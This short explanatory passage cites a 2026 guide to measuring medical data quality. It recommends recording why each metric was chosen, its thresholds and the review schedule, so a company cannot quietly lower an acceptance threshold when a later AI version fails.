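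*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, urges users to record why they chose each metric, any thresholds they set and how often they will check the results. If the company keeps this record with its acceptance rule, it can't quietly lower a threshold when a later version of the AI fails.
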